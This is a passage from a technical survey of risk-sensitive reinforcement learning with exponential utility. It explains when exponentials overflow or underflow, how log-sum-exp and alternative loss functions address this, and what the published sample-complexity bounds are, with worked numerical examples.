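The same result holds for entropic value at risk (EVaR), which an agent can optimise by solving the exponential-utility problem for many values of α. Su and colleagues test this approach on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching 7, going broke or choosing to quit. At EVaR level q = 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately. At q = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 whenever they have more than 1 and quits otherwise, and at q = 0.9 the bets are larger. Because each policy is stationary, a short table listing the bet for each amount of capital describes it completely.

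A total-reward model suits a game, journey or other task that will end, if the designer can estimate the chance of it ending. It doesn't replace discounting that represents interest, because interest makes a later payment worth less even if it is certain to arrive.

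## When do the exponentials overflow or underflow?

A computer can store exp(−αR) only if αR lies within a range set by the number format. Outside that range the result becomes infinity (overflow) or zero (underflow), even when the certainty equivalent is an ordinary number such as −80,000. For a risk-averse agent, large losses cause overflow and large gains cause underflow.

### The range of a number format

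Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. The format reserves a fixed number of bits for the exponent, which limits how large or small a number can be. The largest double-precision number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Its natural logarithm is about 709.8, so exp(709) is finite and exp(710) overflows to infinity.

| Format | Largest number | exp(x) overflows above | exp(x) loses digits below | exp(x) is zero below |
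|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 65,504 | 11.1 | −9.7 | −17.3 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 88.7 | −87.3 | −104.0 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 709.8 | −708.4 | −745.1 |

Between the last two limits, the format keeps fewer digits as numbers get smaller. Take lottery A, which pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, at α = 1. Its certainty equivalent is 102.30, but single precision gives 102.18, because exp(−100) is so small that the format keeps only a digit or two. Some processors set such numbers to zero instead. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training neural networks, has about the same range as single precision but far fewer digits.

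Double precision makes the largest safe exponent only eight times as large as in single precision. Squaring a number doubles its exponent, so computing squared errors between exponentials halves the largest safe exponent, to about 44 in single precision and 355 in double.

### Losses overflow and gains underflow

Whether the exponential overflows or underflows depends only on the product αR. At α = 0.01, double precision overflows for a total loss above about 71,000 and gives zero for a total gain above about 74,500. In single precision, the limits are about 8,900 and 10,400.

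After an overflow, the computed value of E[exp(−αR)] is infinite and the certainty equivalent is minus infinity. After an underflow, the computed expectation is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the certainty equivalent is plus infinity. In both cases the program can no longer compare options. For example, at α = 0.01 it assigns sure gains of 80,000 and 90,000 the same certainty equivalent, plus infinity.

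One outcome is enough to cause an overflow, even if its probability is tiny, because a sum with one infinite term is infinite. Underflow does harm only when the exponentials of all the outcomes underflow. If a good outcome's exponential underflows to zero while a bad one's remains, the good outcome contributed almost nothing to the expectation.

The multiplicative Bellman equation can fail in a third way, when one factor overflows and another underflows. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 loses 80,000 and is then certain to gain 80,000. The total return R is 0, so the true value of exp(−αR) is 1. A program that computes the two factors separately gets infinity for exp(800) and zero for exp(−800). Their product is "not a number" (NaN), which spreads through every later calculation that uses it.

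Long problems reach the limits even if each reward is small. Howard and Matheson's taxi driver earns a certainty equivalent of 8.48 per trip at α = 1, so the exponential value function shrinks by a factor of about 4,800 with each trip. It underflows to zero after about 88 trips in double precision and 13 in single precision.

### Moving the zero or changing the unit

Adding the same sure amount to every return never changes an agent's choice under exponential utility, but it can make the exponentials overflow or underflow. At α = 0.01, lottery A is worth 330 and lottery B, which pays 900 or 500, is worth 654. With an entry fee of 100,000 for either lottery, the true values are −99,670 and −99,346, so B is still better by 324. But the exponents now lie between 991 and 999, so every exponential overflows and the computed value of both lotteries is minus infinity. With a bonus of 100,000 instead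 of the fee, every exponential underflows to zero and both computed values are plus infinity.

A programmer who knows about the fee can subtract it first and add it back at the end. (The log-sum-exp method chooses a suitable constant automatically.)

Switching from dollars to cents without rescaling α has the same effect. At α = 0.01, a loss of $900 gives exp(9), or about 8,100, when the program counts in dollars. When it counts in cents, the same loss gives exp(900), which overflows.

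The rule that Jonnalagadda and colleagues use to choose a coefficient, α = ρ|μ|/σ², adjusts to the unit of the return but doesn't prevent overflow. For a return equal to the mean, the size of the exponent is α|μ| = ρμ²/σ², which is large when the mean is many standard deviations from zero. With ρ = 1, a mean of −1,000 and a standard deviation of 30, the exponent is about 1,111, beyond the limit of double precision. Under this rule, the exponentials are therefore most likely to overflow for predictable returns, even though these carry the least risk.

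### A river crossing with larger rewards

Pereira Neto (2023), in *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when rewards grow and the coefficient stays fixed. The test used a 10 × 10 grid with a river between the start and the goal. The agent can walk up the bank and cross by a bridge, or cross the river directly. In the river, each move carries a 25% chance that the agent is swept one square towards a waterfall, which returns it to the start. Every move has a reward of −1.

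The agent learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps an estimated value for each state–action pair. Pereira Neto's version stores certainty equivalents and uses exponentials only inside the update. With Q for the old estimate, y for the sampled reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and η for the step size, the update is

new Q = −(1/α) log[(1 − η) exp(−αQ) + η exp(−αy)].

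With rewards of −1, this method never overflowed for any α between −1.5 and 1.5. With rewards of −100, it overflowed whenever α was above 0.2, which is close to the threshold implied by the limits of double precision. The bridge route takes 27 moves, so its undiscounted total reward is −2,700. At α = 0.2 the exponent is 540, which is small enough for the exponential to fit in double precision, but at α = 0.3 it is 810, which is too large. Storing the certainty equivalent doesn't prevent overflow if the update still computes the exponential.

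Overflow began above α = 0.1 when a neural network replaced the table of values. A network's estimates can temporarily be much worse than any true value, which may explain the lower threshold.

### Truncating the exponential

Pereira Neto also tested a method that applies the exponential to the prediction error δ, the current estimate minus its one-step target:

new Q = Q + η(1 − exp(αδ)).

The expected update is zero when E[exp(αδ)] = 1, which gives the same certainty equivalent as before. This method broke down more often, even though prediction errors are usually much smaller than total returns. With rewards of −1 and a table of values, it had numerical problems for α above 0.7 and below −1.2.

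A single bad estimate can lead to overflow. Suppose α = 1, the step size is 0.1, and an estimate is 10 too high. Since exp(10) is about 22,026, the update lowers the estimate by about 2,200 instead of 10. If that estimate then enters the target for another state, the error there is also about 2,200, and exp(2,200) overflows. An estimate that is far too low recovers slowly because it rises by at most 0.1 per update. In the experiments, a smaller step size made overflow less frequent, but more runs failed to find a usable policy within the 300 training episodes.

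One published remedy truncates the exponential by replacing it with a straight line of small slope outside the interval from −2M/(1 − γ) to 2M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute reward. With rewards of −1 and a table of values, truncation removed the overflow and helped most for risk-averse coefficients. For most risk-seeking coefficients, the agent still found no policy that reached the goal, and in some runs at least a fifth of the updates in the last episode underflowed. With a neural network, overflow continued and the truncated method did worse than the original.

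The interval comes from a convergence condition and does not depend on the number format. With rewards of −100 and, for example, γ = 0.99, it extends to 20,000 on either side, so even α = 0.1 allows exp(2,000). In the experiments with rewards of −100, overflow recurred in most of the tabular settings and all of the neural network settings. Capping the exponent at 700 instead would prevent overflow in double precision, but it would make the agent almost indifferent between all losses beyond the cap.

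### Does the two-state example overflow?

In the two-state problem from Gosavi and colleagues, one transition has a reward of 68. With a coefficient of 0.3, the algorithm computes exp(20.4), about 7.2 × 10⁸, and repeatedly multiplies it into its estimates. They report overflow within a few iterations.

But their positive coefficient makes the agent risk-seeking. For a risk-averse agent with α = 0.3, the same reward gives exp(−20.4), about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The largest factor in the risk-averse problem, from the reward of −5, is only exp(1.5), about 4.5. Under the best policies, the exponential value function shrinks to about a fifth of its size at each step. At that rate it would underflow in double precision after about 465 steps, but it wouldn't overflow.

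Even the risk-seeking problem has a solution that a computer can store. Each update divides by the estimate for one reference state–action pair:

new Z = (1 − η) Z + η exp(0.3r) × (largest Z in the next state)/(reference Z).

At the solution, the reference value equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of probabilities multiplied by exponentials. For policy (2, 1), which takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, that matrix has the entries

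0.9 exp(1.5) ≈ 4.03, 0.1 exp(20.4) ≈ 7.24 × 10⁷,

0.4 exp(2.1) ≈ 3.27, 0.6 exp(3.6) ≈ 21.96.

Its largest eigenvalue is about 15,389, and the other three policies have smaller ones. This corresponds to a certainty equivalent of log(15,389)/0.3, or about 32.1 per step, compared with an average reward of 11.04. If the reference pair is action 1 in state 1, the four values at the solution are about 15,400, 5.6 × 10⁷, 11,900 and 225, all well within the range of single precision.

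Without the division, the values would overflow after about 9 steps in single precision and 73 in double. Even with it, a run could overflow before reaching the solution. All estimates start at 1, so the first reward of 68 may arrive while the reference value is still close to 1, making the affected estimate jump by hundreds of millions. But overflowing double precision would take about 35 such multiplications before the reference value grew enough to offset them. Gosavi and colleagues give no values from the failed run, so the cause of the overflow is unclear.

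Their general warning is correct for large losses. If the reward of 68 were −68, the risk-averse agent would face exp(20.4) itself.

### Failures with a neural network

Granados and Pacheco trained a critic, a neural network that estimates how good each action is, to estimate the exponential value function directly. Training minimises the squared difference between its estimate Z(s, a) and the one-step target exp(−αr) Z(s′).

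Their first test was CartPole, a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, and the current standard version stops after 500 steps. They tested β values of −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, where β = −α. The next table shows whether the exponentials overflow or underflow in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, when the undiscounted return is 500.

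| β | α | exp(−αR) | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | zero | zero |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | infinity |
| 1 | −1 | infinity | infinity |

The results over 200,000 steps match this pattern. For both negative values of β, the estimates and the gradients (the signals that adjust the network) were almost zero, so the network had little to learn from. For both positive values, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard risk-neutral network. Only one of the four values of β produced an optimal policy.

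The printed target may confound this result, because it uses the largest Z among the next actions for every β. A risk-averse agent should use the smallest, because a lower Z is better when β is negative. If the program also used the largest, the risk-averse runs would have learned to value the worst actions. The maximum is probably a misprint and not the cause of the failures, because the paper's repaired critic has the same maximum in its printed target and still learned an optimal policy for all four values of β.

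An earlier version of the paper also includes a test on an inverted pendulum, a continuous version of CartPole, with random noise in the reward on one side of the track. Granados and Pacheco ran an existing algorithm that learns the exponential value function, without their fixes. At β = 1 and β = −1, it earned low returns and did not consistently seek or avoid the noisy region. The standard pendulum task gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, so a successful policy would produce exponentials outside the range of even double precision.

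### A grid that may not overflow

The same paper describes a failure that occurred without a neural network. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. The penalty is 1 for each move and 10 for falling off the cliff, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.85. After 50,000 episodes, the agent trained with α = 1 took a long route away from the cliff, and the agent trained with α = −1 took a short route beside it. With α = 10, the estimated values exploded and the agent never reached its destination.

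Granados and Pacheco treat this as a numerical instability, but the exponents are probably too small to overflow double precision. If the costs are discounted in the usual way, no return is much worse than −10, so exp(−αR) is at most around exp(100) or exp(110). That exceeds the single-precision limit but is far below the double-precision one.

Two other explanations are possible. A handful of random falls can determine the estimates, because each fall contributes about 10⁴³ to an average. The policy could also be correct. Wandering forever loses at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, after discounting. If the route to the destination passes near the cliff, an extremely risk-averse agent may prefer that loss to any chance of falling and losing 10.

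### Expectations that are truly infinite

Sometimes E[exp(−αR)] is infinite in exact arithmetic, and no number format can help. Take the earlier process with random termination, but with a cost of 1 per step instead of 0.2. It still has a 10% chance of stopping after each step. If N is the number of steps, the total cost is N, and

E[exp(αN)] = Σ 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ exp(αn),

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each term is 0.9 exp(α) times the one before, so the sum is finite only if 0.9 exp(α) is below 1. This requires α to be less than log(10/9), or about 0.105. The average return is −10, but the certainty equivalent falls steeply near the limit:

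| α | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −13.4 |
| 0.1 | −30.3 |
| 0.105 | −54.6 |
| 0.106 or more | minus infinity |

Above the limit, the disutility of an episode grows faster with its length than its probability falls, so the agent would accept any finite sure loss to avoid the process.

A program can easily miss this. The formula for the sum, 0.1 exp(α)/(1 − 0.9 exp(α)), gives −1.23 at α = 0.2. The average of a positive quantity cannot be negative, so the formula no longer applies. With repeated Bellman updates, the estimate grows by about 10% each time and overflows double precision only after some 7,500 updates. If the program stops earlier, it returns a meaningless finite number. Averages over sampled episodes are also always finite. At α = 0.2, a thousand episodes typically give a certainty equivalent of roughly −30 and a million give roughly −60, and the estimate keeps falling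 as the sample grows.

In larger problems, the corresponding test is the earlier condition that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix B is below 1. Policy iteration has to start from a policy that passes this test, and Su and colleagues know of no practical way to find one. Their other two methods, repeated updates from zero and linear programming, don't need such a starting point. Su and colleagues leave open how sensitive the methods are to rounding errors in the exponentials. The steep fall near α = 0.105 suggests that small errors can have a large effect when the eigenvalue is close to 1.

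The expected exponential can't be truly infinite if the number of steps and the rewards are both bounded, or if rewards are bounded and discounted. It can be infinite after a single step if losses have no upper limit. For example, if a loss follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, its expected exponential is 1/(1 − 50α), which is finite only for α below 0.02. A normally distributed loss also has no upper limit, but its expected exponential is finite for every α.

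### When direct calculation is safe

A designer can check the range of the exponent before running anything. If every reward is at most r in absolute value, the exponent over T steps is at most αrT in absolute value. With a discount factor γ and no limit on the number of steps, the bound is αr/(1 − γ). For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so direct calculation works for α up to about 0.87 in single precision and 7 in double. Squaring the exponentials halves these limits.

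A very small α can also cause numerical errors. When αR is close to zero, exp(−αR) is close to 1, and rounding it to single precision can change it by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Converting back to units of reward divides this error by α, so at α = 10⁻⁶ one rounding can shift the certainty equivalent by about 0.06.

Methods that search over many coefficients are likely to leave the safe range. To find the policy with the best entropic value at risk (EVaR), Su and colleagues solve the exponential problem on a grid of α values that extends to at least log(1/q)/d, where q is the risk level and d the required precision. For q = 0.2 and d = 0.01, this bound is about 161. With α that large, a total loss of 4.5 is enough to make the exponential overflow in double precision.

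By contrast, Jonnalagadda and colleagues use α = 0.01 on another cliff problem, where their risk-averse agent finishes in about 17 steps. With the usual penalties of 1 per step and 100 per fall, the exponent is about 0.17 for those steps, and a fall adds 1.

Training a language model on problems with checkable answers can be just as safe. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses exponential utility to make a model find more varied solutions to mathematics problems. Each complete response receives a single reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so rewards don't accumulate over steps. The objective is risk-seeking, with β of 2, 4 or 8, which corresponds to a negative α. The largest exponential is exp(8), or about 2,981, and the sum over 16 correct responses would be about 47,700, which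 fits in half precision.

The weight that each response receives in training is also bounded. With N responses to the same problem, it is

(1/β) × (exp(βr)/average of exp(βr) − 1).

No single exponential can exceed N times the average, so the weight is at most (N − 1)/β. With one correct answer among 16 and β = 8, the correct answer has a weight of about 1.87 and each wrong one about −0.12. Jiang and colleagues still advise against a very large β because it slows learning, not because it causes overflow. They find that β = 2 gives a good balance between the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of several answers is correct.

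## Does working with logarithms solve the problem?

Working with logarithms solves the overflow problem for an agent that knows the transition probabilities, because it can calculate every certainty equivalent without forming a large exponential. For an agent that learns from samples, the logarithm of a sample average is still a biased estimate of the logarithm of the expectation. Rare bad outcomes can also account for most of the expectation, so the agent may need an enormous number of samples to see enough of them.

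### The log-sum-exp shift

Suppose α = 1 and a return is equally likely to be −1,000 or −1,001. Direct evaluation needs exp(1,000) and exp(1,001). Both overflow, so the computed certainty equivalent is minus infinity. The log-sum-exp shift takes out the largest exponent first. For exponents xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, let m be the largest exponent. Then

log Σ pᵢ exp(xᵢ) = m + log Σ pᵢ exp(xᵢ − m).

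Here m is 1,001, and the right-hand side is

1,001 + log(½ exp(−1) + ½ exp(0)) ≈ 1,001 − 0.38 = 1,000.62.

The certainty equivalent is therefore about −1,000.62.

After the shift, the largest exponent is zero, so no exponential exceeds 1. Some may underflow to zero, but only when they are negligible beside the largest. By translation invariance, the shift is equivalent to subtracting the worst return from every return and adding it back at the end. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) bounds the rounding error of the shifted calculation. For the closely related softmax function, *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes shifted evaluation as forward stable, meaning that small rounding errors along the way cause only a small error in the result.

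This solves the overflow problem for planning with known probabilities. In its certainty-equivalent form, the Bellman equation is a log-sum-exp with exponents −α(r + C(s′)), so the agent can apply the shift in every state and store only certainty equivalents. At α = 0.01, the shifted method correctly gives 0 for a loss of 80,000 followed by a certain gain of 80,000, where the direct method multiplied infinity by zero. Long problems don't cause overflow either, since the taxi driver's certainty equivalent after 1,000 trips at α = 1 is only about 8,480.

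The shift can't make an infinite expectation finite, and it removes the overflow that would have warned of one. For the process that costs 1 per step and has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the certainty equivalent at α = 0.2 is minus infinity. With the shift, the estimate falls by about 0.47 per update forever and never overflows, so the program needs a separate test for divergence.

### One sample inside the logarithm

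A learning agent doesn't have the probabilities pᵢ. It sees one next state at a time, which gives it a single target, y = r + C(s′). The logarithm of a single exponential simply undoes it:

−(1/α) log exp(−αy) = y.

The coefficient α has disappeared. If the agent averages many such targets, it gets E[y], the risk-neutral value. For lottery A, which pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, this value is 820 for every α. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the reason an agent working with logarithms can't learn from the returns of single trajectories.

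The agent must average the exponentials first and take the logarithm afterwards. With a table of values, it can do this without overflow. Pereira Neto's Q-learning update averages exp(−αQ) and exp(−αy) inside the logarithm, where Q is the old estimate, so the shift applies, with m as the larger of −αQ and −αy. With this change, the update itself would not have overflowed in the river-crossing tests. A neural network is harder to repair in this way, because training moves its output towards one sampled target at a time. A squared error on y teaches it the risk-neutral value, and a squared error on exp(−αy) brings the overflow back. (Other loss functions avoid this choice.)

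### Several samples inside the logarithm

Suppose instead that the agent collects n returns and calculates

Ĉ = −(1/α) log[(exp(−αR₁) + … + exp(−αR_n))/n].

The average inside the brackets is an unbiased estimate of E[exp(−αR)], but Ĉ is not an unbiased estimate of the certainty equivalent. The function −log x is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of Ĉ is at least C(R). It is strictly greater unless the return is certain. For lottery A, the average estimates are:

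| Samples inside the logarithm | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 820 |
| 2 | 806 | 760 |
| 10 | 790 | 507 |
| 100 | 785 | 335 |
| Exact certainty equivalent | 784 | 330 |

For large n the bias is roughly v/(2αn), where v is the variance of exp(−αR) divided by the square of its mean.

The error always makes the risky option look better than it is. An agent with α = 0.01 should prefer a sure 600 to lottery A. But there is a 35% chance that ten samples of the lottery will not include the payment of 100, in which case the agent values the lottery at 900 and chooses it.

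*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* shows the same effect in insurance. An insurer sets a premium from past losses, which follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. At α = 2, the lowest premium it should accept is about 3.27. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated the premium even with 500 recorded losses. This is to be expected, because at α = 2 the relative variance of the exponential is about 200 million.

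The paper's remedy is to fit a distribution to the recorded losses, draw artificial data sets from it, measure how far the estimate typically falls short, and correct for the difference. Redrawing from the recorded losses isn't enough, because it can't produce a loss larger than any on record. The distribution is therefore fitted with special attention to the tail, and the correction depends on an assumption about losses not yet observed.

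### High variance without overflow

An agent could avoid the bias by averaging exp(−αR) and never taking a logarithm, since both quantities rank policies in the same way. The average would still be unreliable. If R is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[exp(−αR)] = exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2) and E[exp(−2αR)] = exp(−2αμ + 2α²σ²).

The relative variance is the second expectation divided by the square of the first, minus 1:

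v = exp(α²σ²) − 1.

The average of n independent exponentials has a relative standard error of √(v/n), so reducing it to 10% takes 100v samples. A 10% error in the expectation shifts the certainty equivalent by about 0.1/α. The last column of the table gives the number of samples needed to estimate the plain average return with the same error.

| ασ | Samples for the exponential | Samples for the plain average |
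|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 25 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,360 | 400 |
| 3 | about 810,000 | 900 |

v does not depend on the mean μ, so shifting the returns does not change it. Overflow need not occur either. With α = 0.01, μ = 0 and σ = 300, even a return ten standard deviations below the mean gives exp(30), which fits easily in single precision.

Most of the samples contribute little to the estimate because the expectation depends mainly on returns that seldom occur. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(−αR) moves its centre down by ασ². At ασ = 3, half of the expectation therefore comes from returns more than three standard deviations below the mean, which occur about once in 740 samples. At ασ = 5, half comes from returns more than five standard deviations below the mean, which occur about once in 3.5 million. An agent with 10,000 samples would almost certainly see none of these, and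 it could not tell from its data that its estimate was too high.

If rewards are independent from step to step, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially. The Bellman equation can reduce this number. Take 100 steps with independent, normally distributed rewards and ασ = 0.3 for each step, so that ασ = 3 for the total. To reach a 10% error, an agent that averages exp(−αR) over whole trajectories needs about 810,000 trajectories. If the agent can rely on the steps being independent, it can estimate the expected exponential of each reward separately and multiply the 100 results, which takes about 940 trajectories for the same error. This saving isn't available when a single rare transition determines most of the return.

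### Trajectory policy gradients

A policy gradient method uses sampled trajectories to adjust the parameters θ of a random policy in the direction that improves the objective, without estimating values. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) derived such a gradient for the entropic certainty equivalent in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*.

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the policy, and let Z be the sum of p(τ) exp(−αR(τ)) over all trajectories. Only p(τ) depends on θ, and its gradient is p(τ) times the gradient of log p(τ). Write G(τ) for the gradient of log p(τ). The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so G(τ) is the sum of the gradients of log π(a|s) over the actions taken, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. The agent can therefore calculate G without a model. Then

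∇Z = E[exp(−αR) G].

The objective is C = −(1/α) log Z, so dividing by Z and multiplying by −1/α gives

∇C = −(1/α) E[exp(−αR) G]/Z = −(1/α) E[exp(−α(R − C)) G].

Nass and colleagues use the same weights, but their policy draws the settings of a robot's controller once per episode instead of an action at each step.

Since G averages zero, adding a constant to the weight doesn't change the gradient. The agent can therefore give each trajectory the weight

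(1 − exp(−α(R − C)))/α.

As α approaches zero, the weight becomes R − E[R], the usual risk-neutral weight with the average return subtracted. For larger α, a good trajectory's weight can't exceed 1/α, but a bad one's can be hugely negative, so learning depends mainly on the worst trajectories in each batch.

Granados and Pacheco point out that the unnormalised estimate, exp(−αR) G, is unbiased but numerically unstable because it scales with the exponentiated return. To prevent overflow, an agent can divide every exponential in the batch by the largest one, giving weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, and estimate the gradient as

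−(1/α) (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n)/(w₁ + … + w_n).

The common factor cancels, as in the log-sum-exp shift. The ratio is slightly biased, because its denominator is itself an estimate of Z.

Working with logarithms doesn't remove the variance. The usual measure of it is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give about the same precision. For n trajectories it is roughly n/(1 + v), or n exp(−α²σ²) when returns are normal. With 10,000 trajectories, it is about 3,700 at ασ = 1, 180 at ασ = 2 and one at ασ = 3. An agent that calculates the effective sample size from its own batch, as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², will usually overestimate it, because the batch lacks the most extreme returns. At ασ = 3, about a fifth of the true expectation comes from returns worse than the worst one in a typical batch of 10,000.

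Nass and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm learning to hit a shuttlecock, with 35 simulated attempts per update. Training curves were noisier with risk aversion, although policies trained with α = 1 or 2 ended with a higher average return than the risk-neutral one. The variance of the return differed so much between runs that they could not draw a firm conclusion about it, and they did not obtain the range of cautious and aggressive strokes they wanted. They attribute this partly to the hardware and partly to exploration. The method counts the randomness of the agent's exploration as risk, so a risk-averse update tends to reduce exploration, and learning may stop too early.

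Maddison and colleagues reduce the variance by running K trajectories together. After each step, they copy trajectories at random in proportion to exp(−αr), so a risk-averse agent simulates more of the trajectories that are going badly. Multiplying together the average of exp(−αr) from each step gives an unbiased estimate of E[exp(−αR)], and the logarithm of this product is a sum of moderate terms. Because of Jensen's inequality, the estimated risk-averse value is still too high on average for any finite K, and with K = 1 the method returns the plain average. In their test on a deterministic grid, risk-seeking agents reached a goal that an ordinary policy gradient missed even with 64 trajectories. The test had no random disasters, so it isn't evidence about risk-averse learning.

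### How much data does any algorithm need?

Better algorithms can reduce this difficulty, but theorems show that they can't remove it in the worst case. The results below assume rewards between 0 and 1. Most of them also cover risk-seeking agents, so α stands for the absolute value of the coefficient.

The earliest bounds concern regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the optimal certainty equivalent over K episodes of H steps. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the regret of its algorithms is at most about exp(3αH²)√K, leaving out other factors that are not exponential, and gives a lower bound of about exp(αH/2)√K for any algorithm. Certainty equivalents lie between 0 and H, so the regret can never exceed KH, and the exponential factor does not come from the units in which regret is measured.

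The gap between the two bounds was huge. At α = 0.1 and H = 100, the factor in the upper bound is exp(3,000). Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) reduced it to exp(αH), or about 22,000, in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their earlier proof compared values in units of reward, and an error could grow by a factor of exp(αH) at every step. The new proof compares the exponentials directly, which limits the growth to a factor of exp(α) per step. They also changed the exploration bonus, which makes rarely tried actions look better, so that it shrinks as fewer steps remain.

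Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, report errors in the proof of the lower bound. Their replacement bound has a factor of exp(αH/6) and applies only to risk-seeking agents.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, settle the question for undiscounted problems, whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking. They bound the number of episodes the agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best. Both their lower bound and the guarantee for their algorithm grow as exp(αG)/ε² when ε is small, where G is the largest possible return in one episode.

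A simplified version of their risk-averse construction shows why. Two actions each lead to a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps. One always works. The other fails with probability exp(−10), about one in 22,000, and then pays nothing. The average returns differ by less than 0.005, so a risk-neutral agent can ignore the difference. At α = 0.1, the reliable action is worth 100 and the other is worth

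−10 log[(1 − exp(−10)) exp(−10) + exp(−10)] ≈ 93.07.

Working with logarithms cannot reveal a failure that has not been observed. After 22,000 trials of the unreliable action, there is still a 37% chance that it has never failed.

The same quantities explain why the exponent is αG rather than the 2αG that a direct conversion of the regret bounds would give. If the return R lies between 0 and G, then X = exp(−αR) lies between exp(−αG) and 1. Since X² ≤ X, the relative variance of X is at most 1/E[X], which is at most exp(αG). Earlier proofs allowed for a relative variance as large as exp(2αG).

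For the nested discounted criterion, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, first released in 2025, let the agent request samples from any state and action, and proved an upper bound with a factor of exp(2α/(1 − γ)) and a lower bound with a factor of exp(α/(1 − γ)). Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and reduced the factor in the upper bound to exp(α/(1 − γ)), leaving only a polynomial gap between the two bounds. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor falls from about 485 million to 22,000. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proves a lower bound with the same exponential growth for learning from a fixed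 data set.

| Problem | Exponential factor, upper bound | Exponential factor, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, undiscounted: Fei and colleagues (2020) | exp(3αH²) | exp(αH/2), proof disputed |
| Regret, undiscounted: Fei and colleagues (2021) | exp(αH) | none new |
| Regret, undiscounted: Liang and Luo | exp(αH) | exp(αH/6), risk-seeking only |
| Episodes, undiscounted: Essakine and Vernade | exp(αG) | exp(αG) |
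| Samples, nested discounted: Mortensen and Talebi | exp(2α/(1 − γ)) | exp(α/(1 − γ)) |
| Samples, nested discounted: Bahrami and colleagues | exp(α/(1 − γ)) | none new |

When α is fixed, exponential growth with the horizon is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, but it is mild if α times the largest possible return is small. At α = 0.01 and H = 100, for example, the factor exp(αH) is about 2.7. Many problems, such as the one with 100 independent rewards, are also easier than the worst case. The lower bounds apply to an agent that must learn the failure rate by trial. If an engineer already knows from component tests that an action fails once in 22,000 attempts, they can put that rate in the model, and the log-sum-exp shift then gives the certainty equivalent to within rounding error.

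## Can a different loss function learn the same values stably?

A different loss function can remove one of the two causes of instability. With the Itakura–Saito loss, a critic learns correct certainty equivalents from single samples, and the size of its updates doesn't depend on whether returns are near zero or in the thousands. But the loss still contains an exponential of the prediction error, so training can still be noisy or overflow when returns vary widely relative to 1/α.

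A loss function measures how far a critic's estimate is from its target. Training moves the estimate in small steps against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, so the estimate settles where the gradient averages zero. Let V be the estimate for the current state, y = r + V(s′) the sampled target, and δ = V − y the prediction error. The gradient of the squared error δ²/2 is δ, so V settles at the average target, which is the risk-neutral value. A critic for exponential utility should instead settle at the certainty equivalent C(y), the V for which E[exp(αδ)] equals 1.

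### Squared error between exponentials

The obvious alternative is to compare exponentials:

L = (exp(−αV) − exp(−αy))²/(2α²).

This has the right minimum, because the average of exp(−αy) is its best prediction under squared error. According to Udovichenko and colleagues, most earlier learning methods for exponential utility use it. Substituting y = V − δ shows what is wrong with it:

L = exp(−2αV) × (exp(αδ) − 1)²/(2α²).

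The first factor depends on the level of V, so it is huge when V is low and tiny when V is high. The second factor depends only on the prediction error δ and is close to δ²/2 when δ is small.

Lottery A pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, so at α = 0.01 it is worth 330. With an entry fee of 1,000 it is worth −670, and exp(−2αV) is about 660,000. With a bonus of 1,000 it is worth 1,330, and exp(−2αV) is about 3 × 10⁻¹². None of the exponentials overflows, but a step size that suits one version is wrong for the other by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

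The same thing happens within a single problem. The taxi driver at α = 1 gains 8.48 per trip, so each additional trip remaining divides the factor by about 23 million. A network that shares its weights across all states will fit the states near the end well and the rest poorly.

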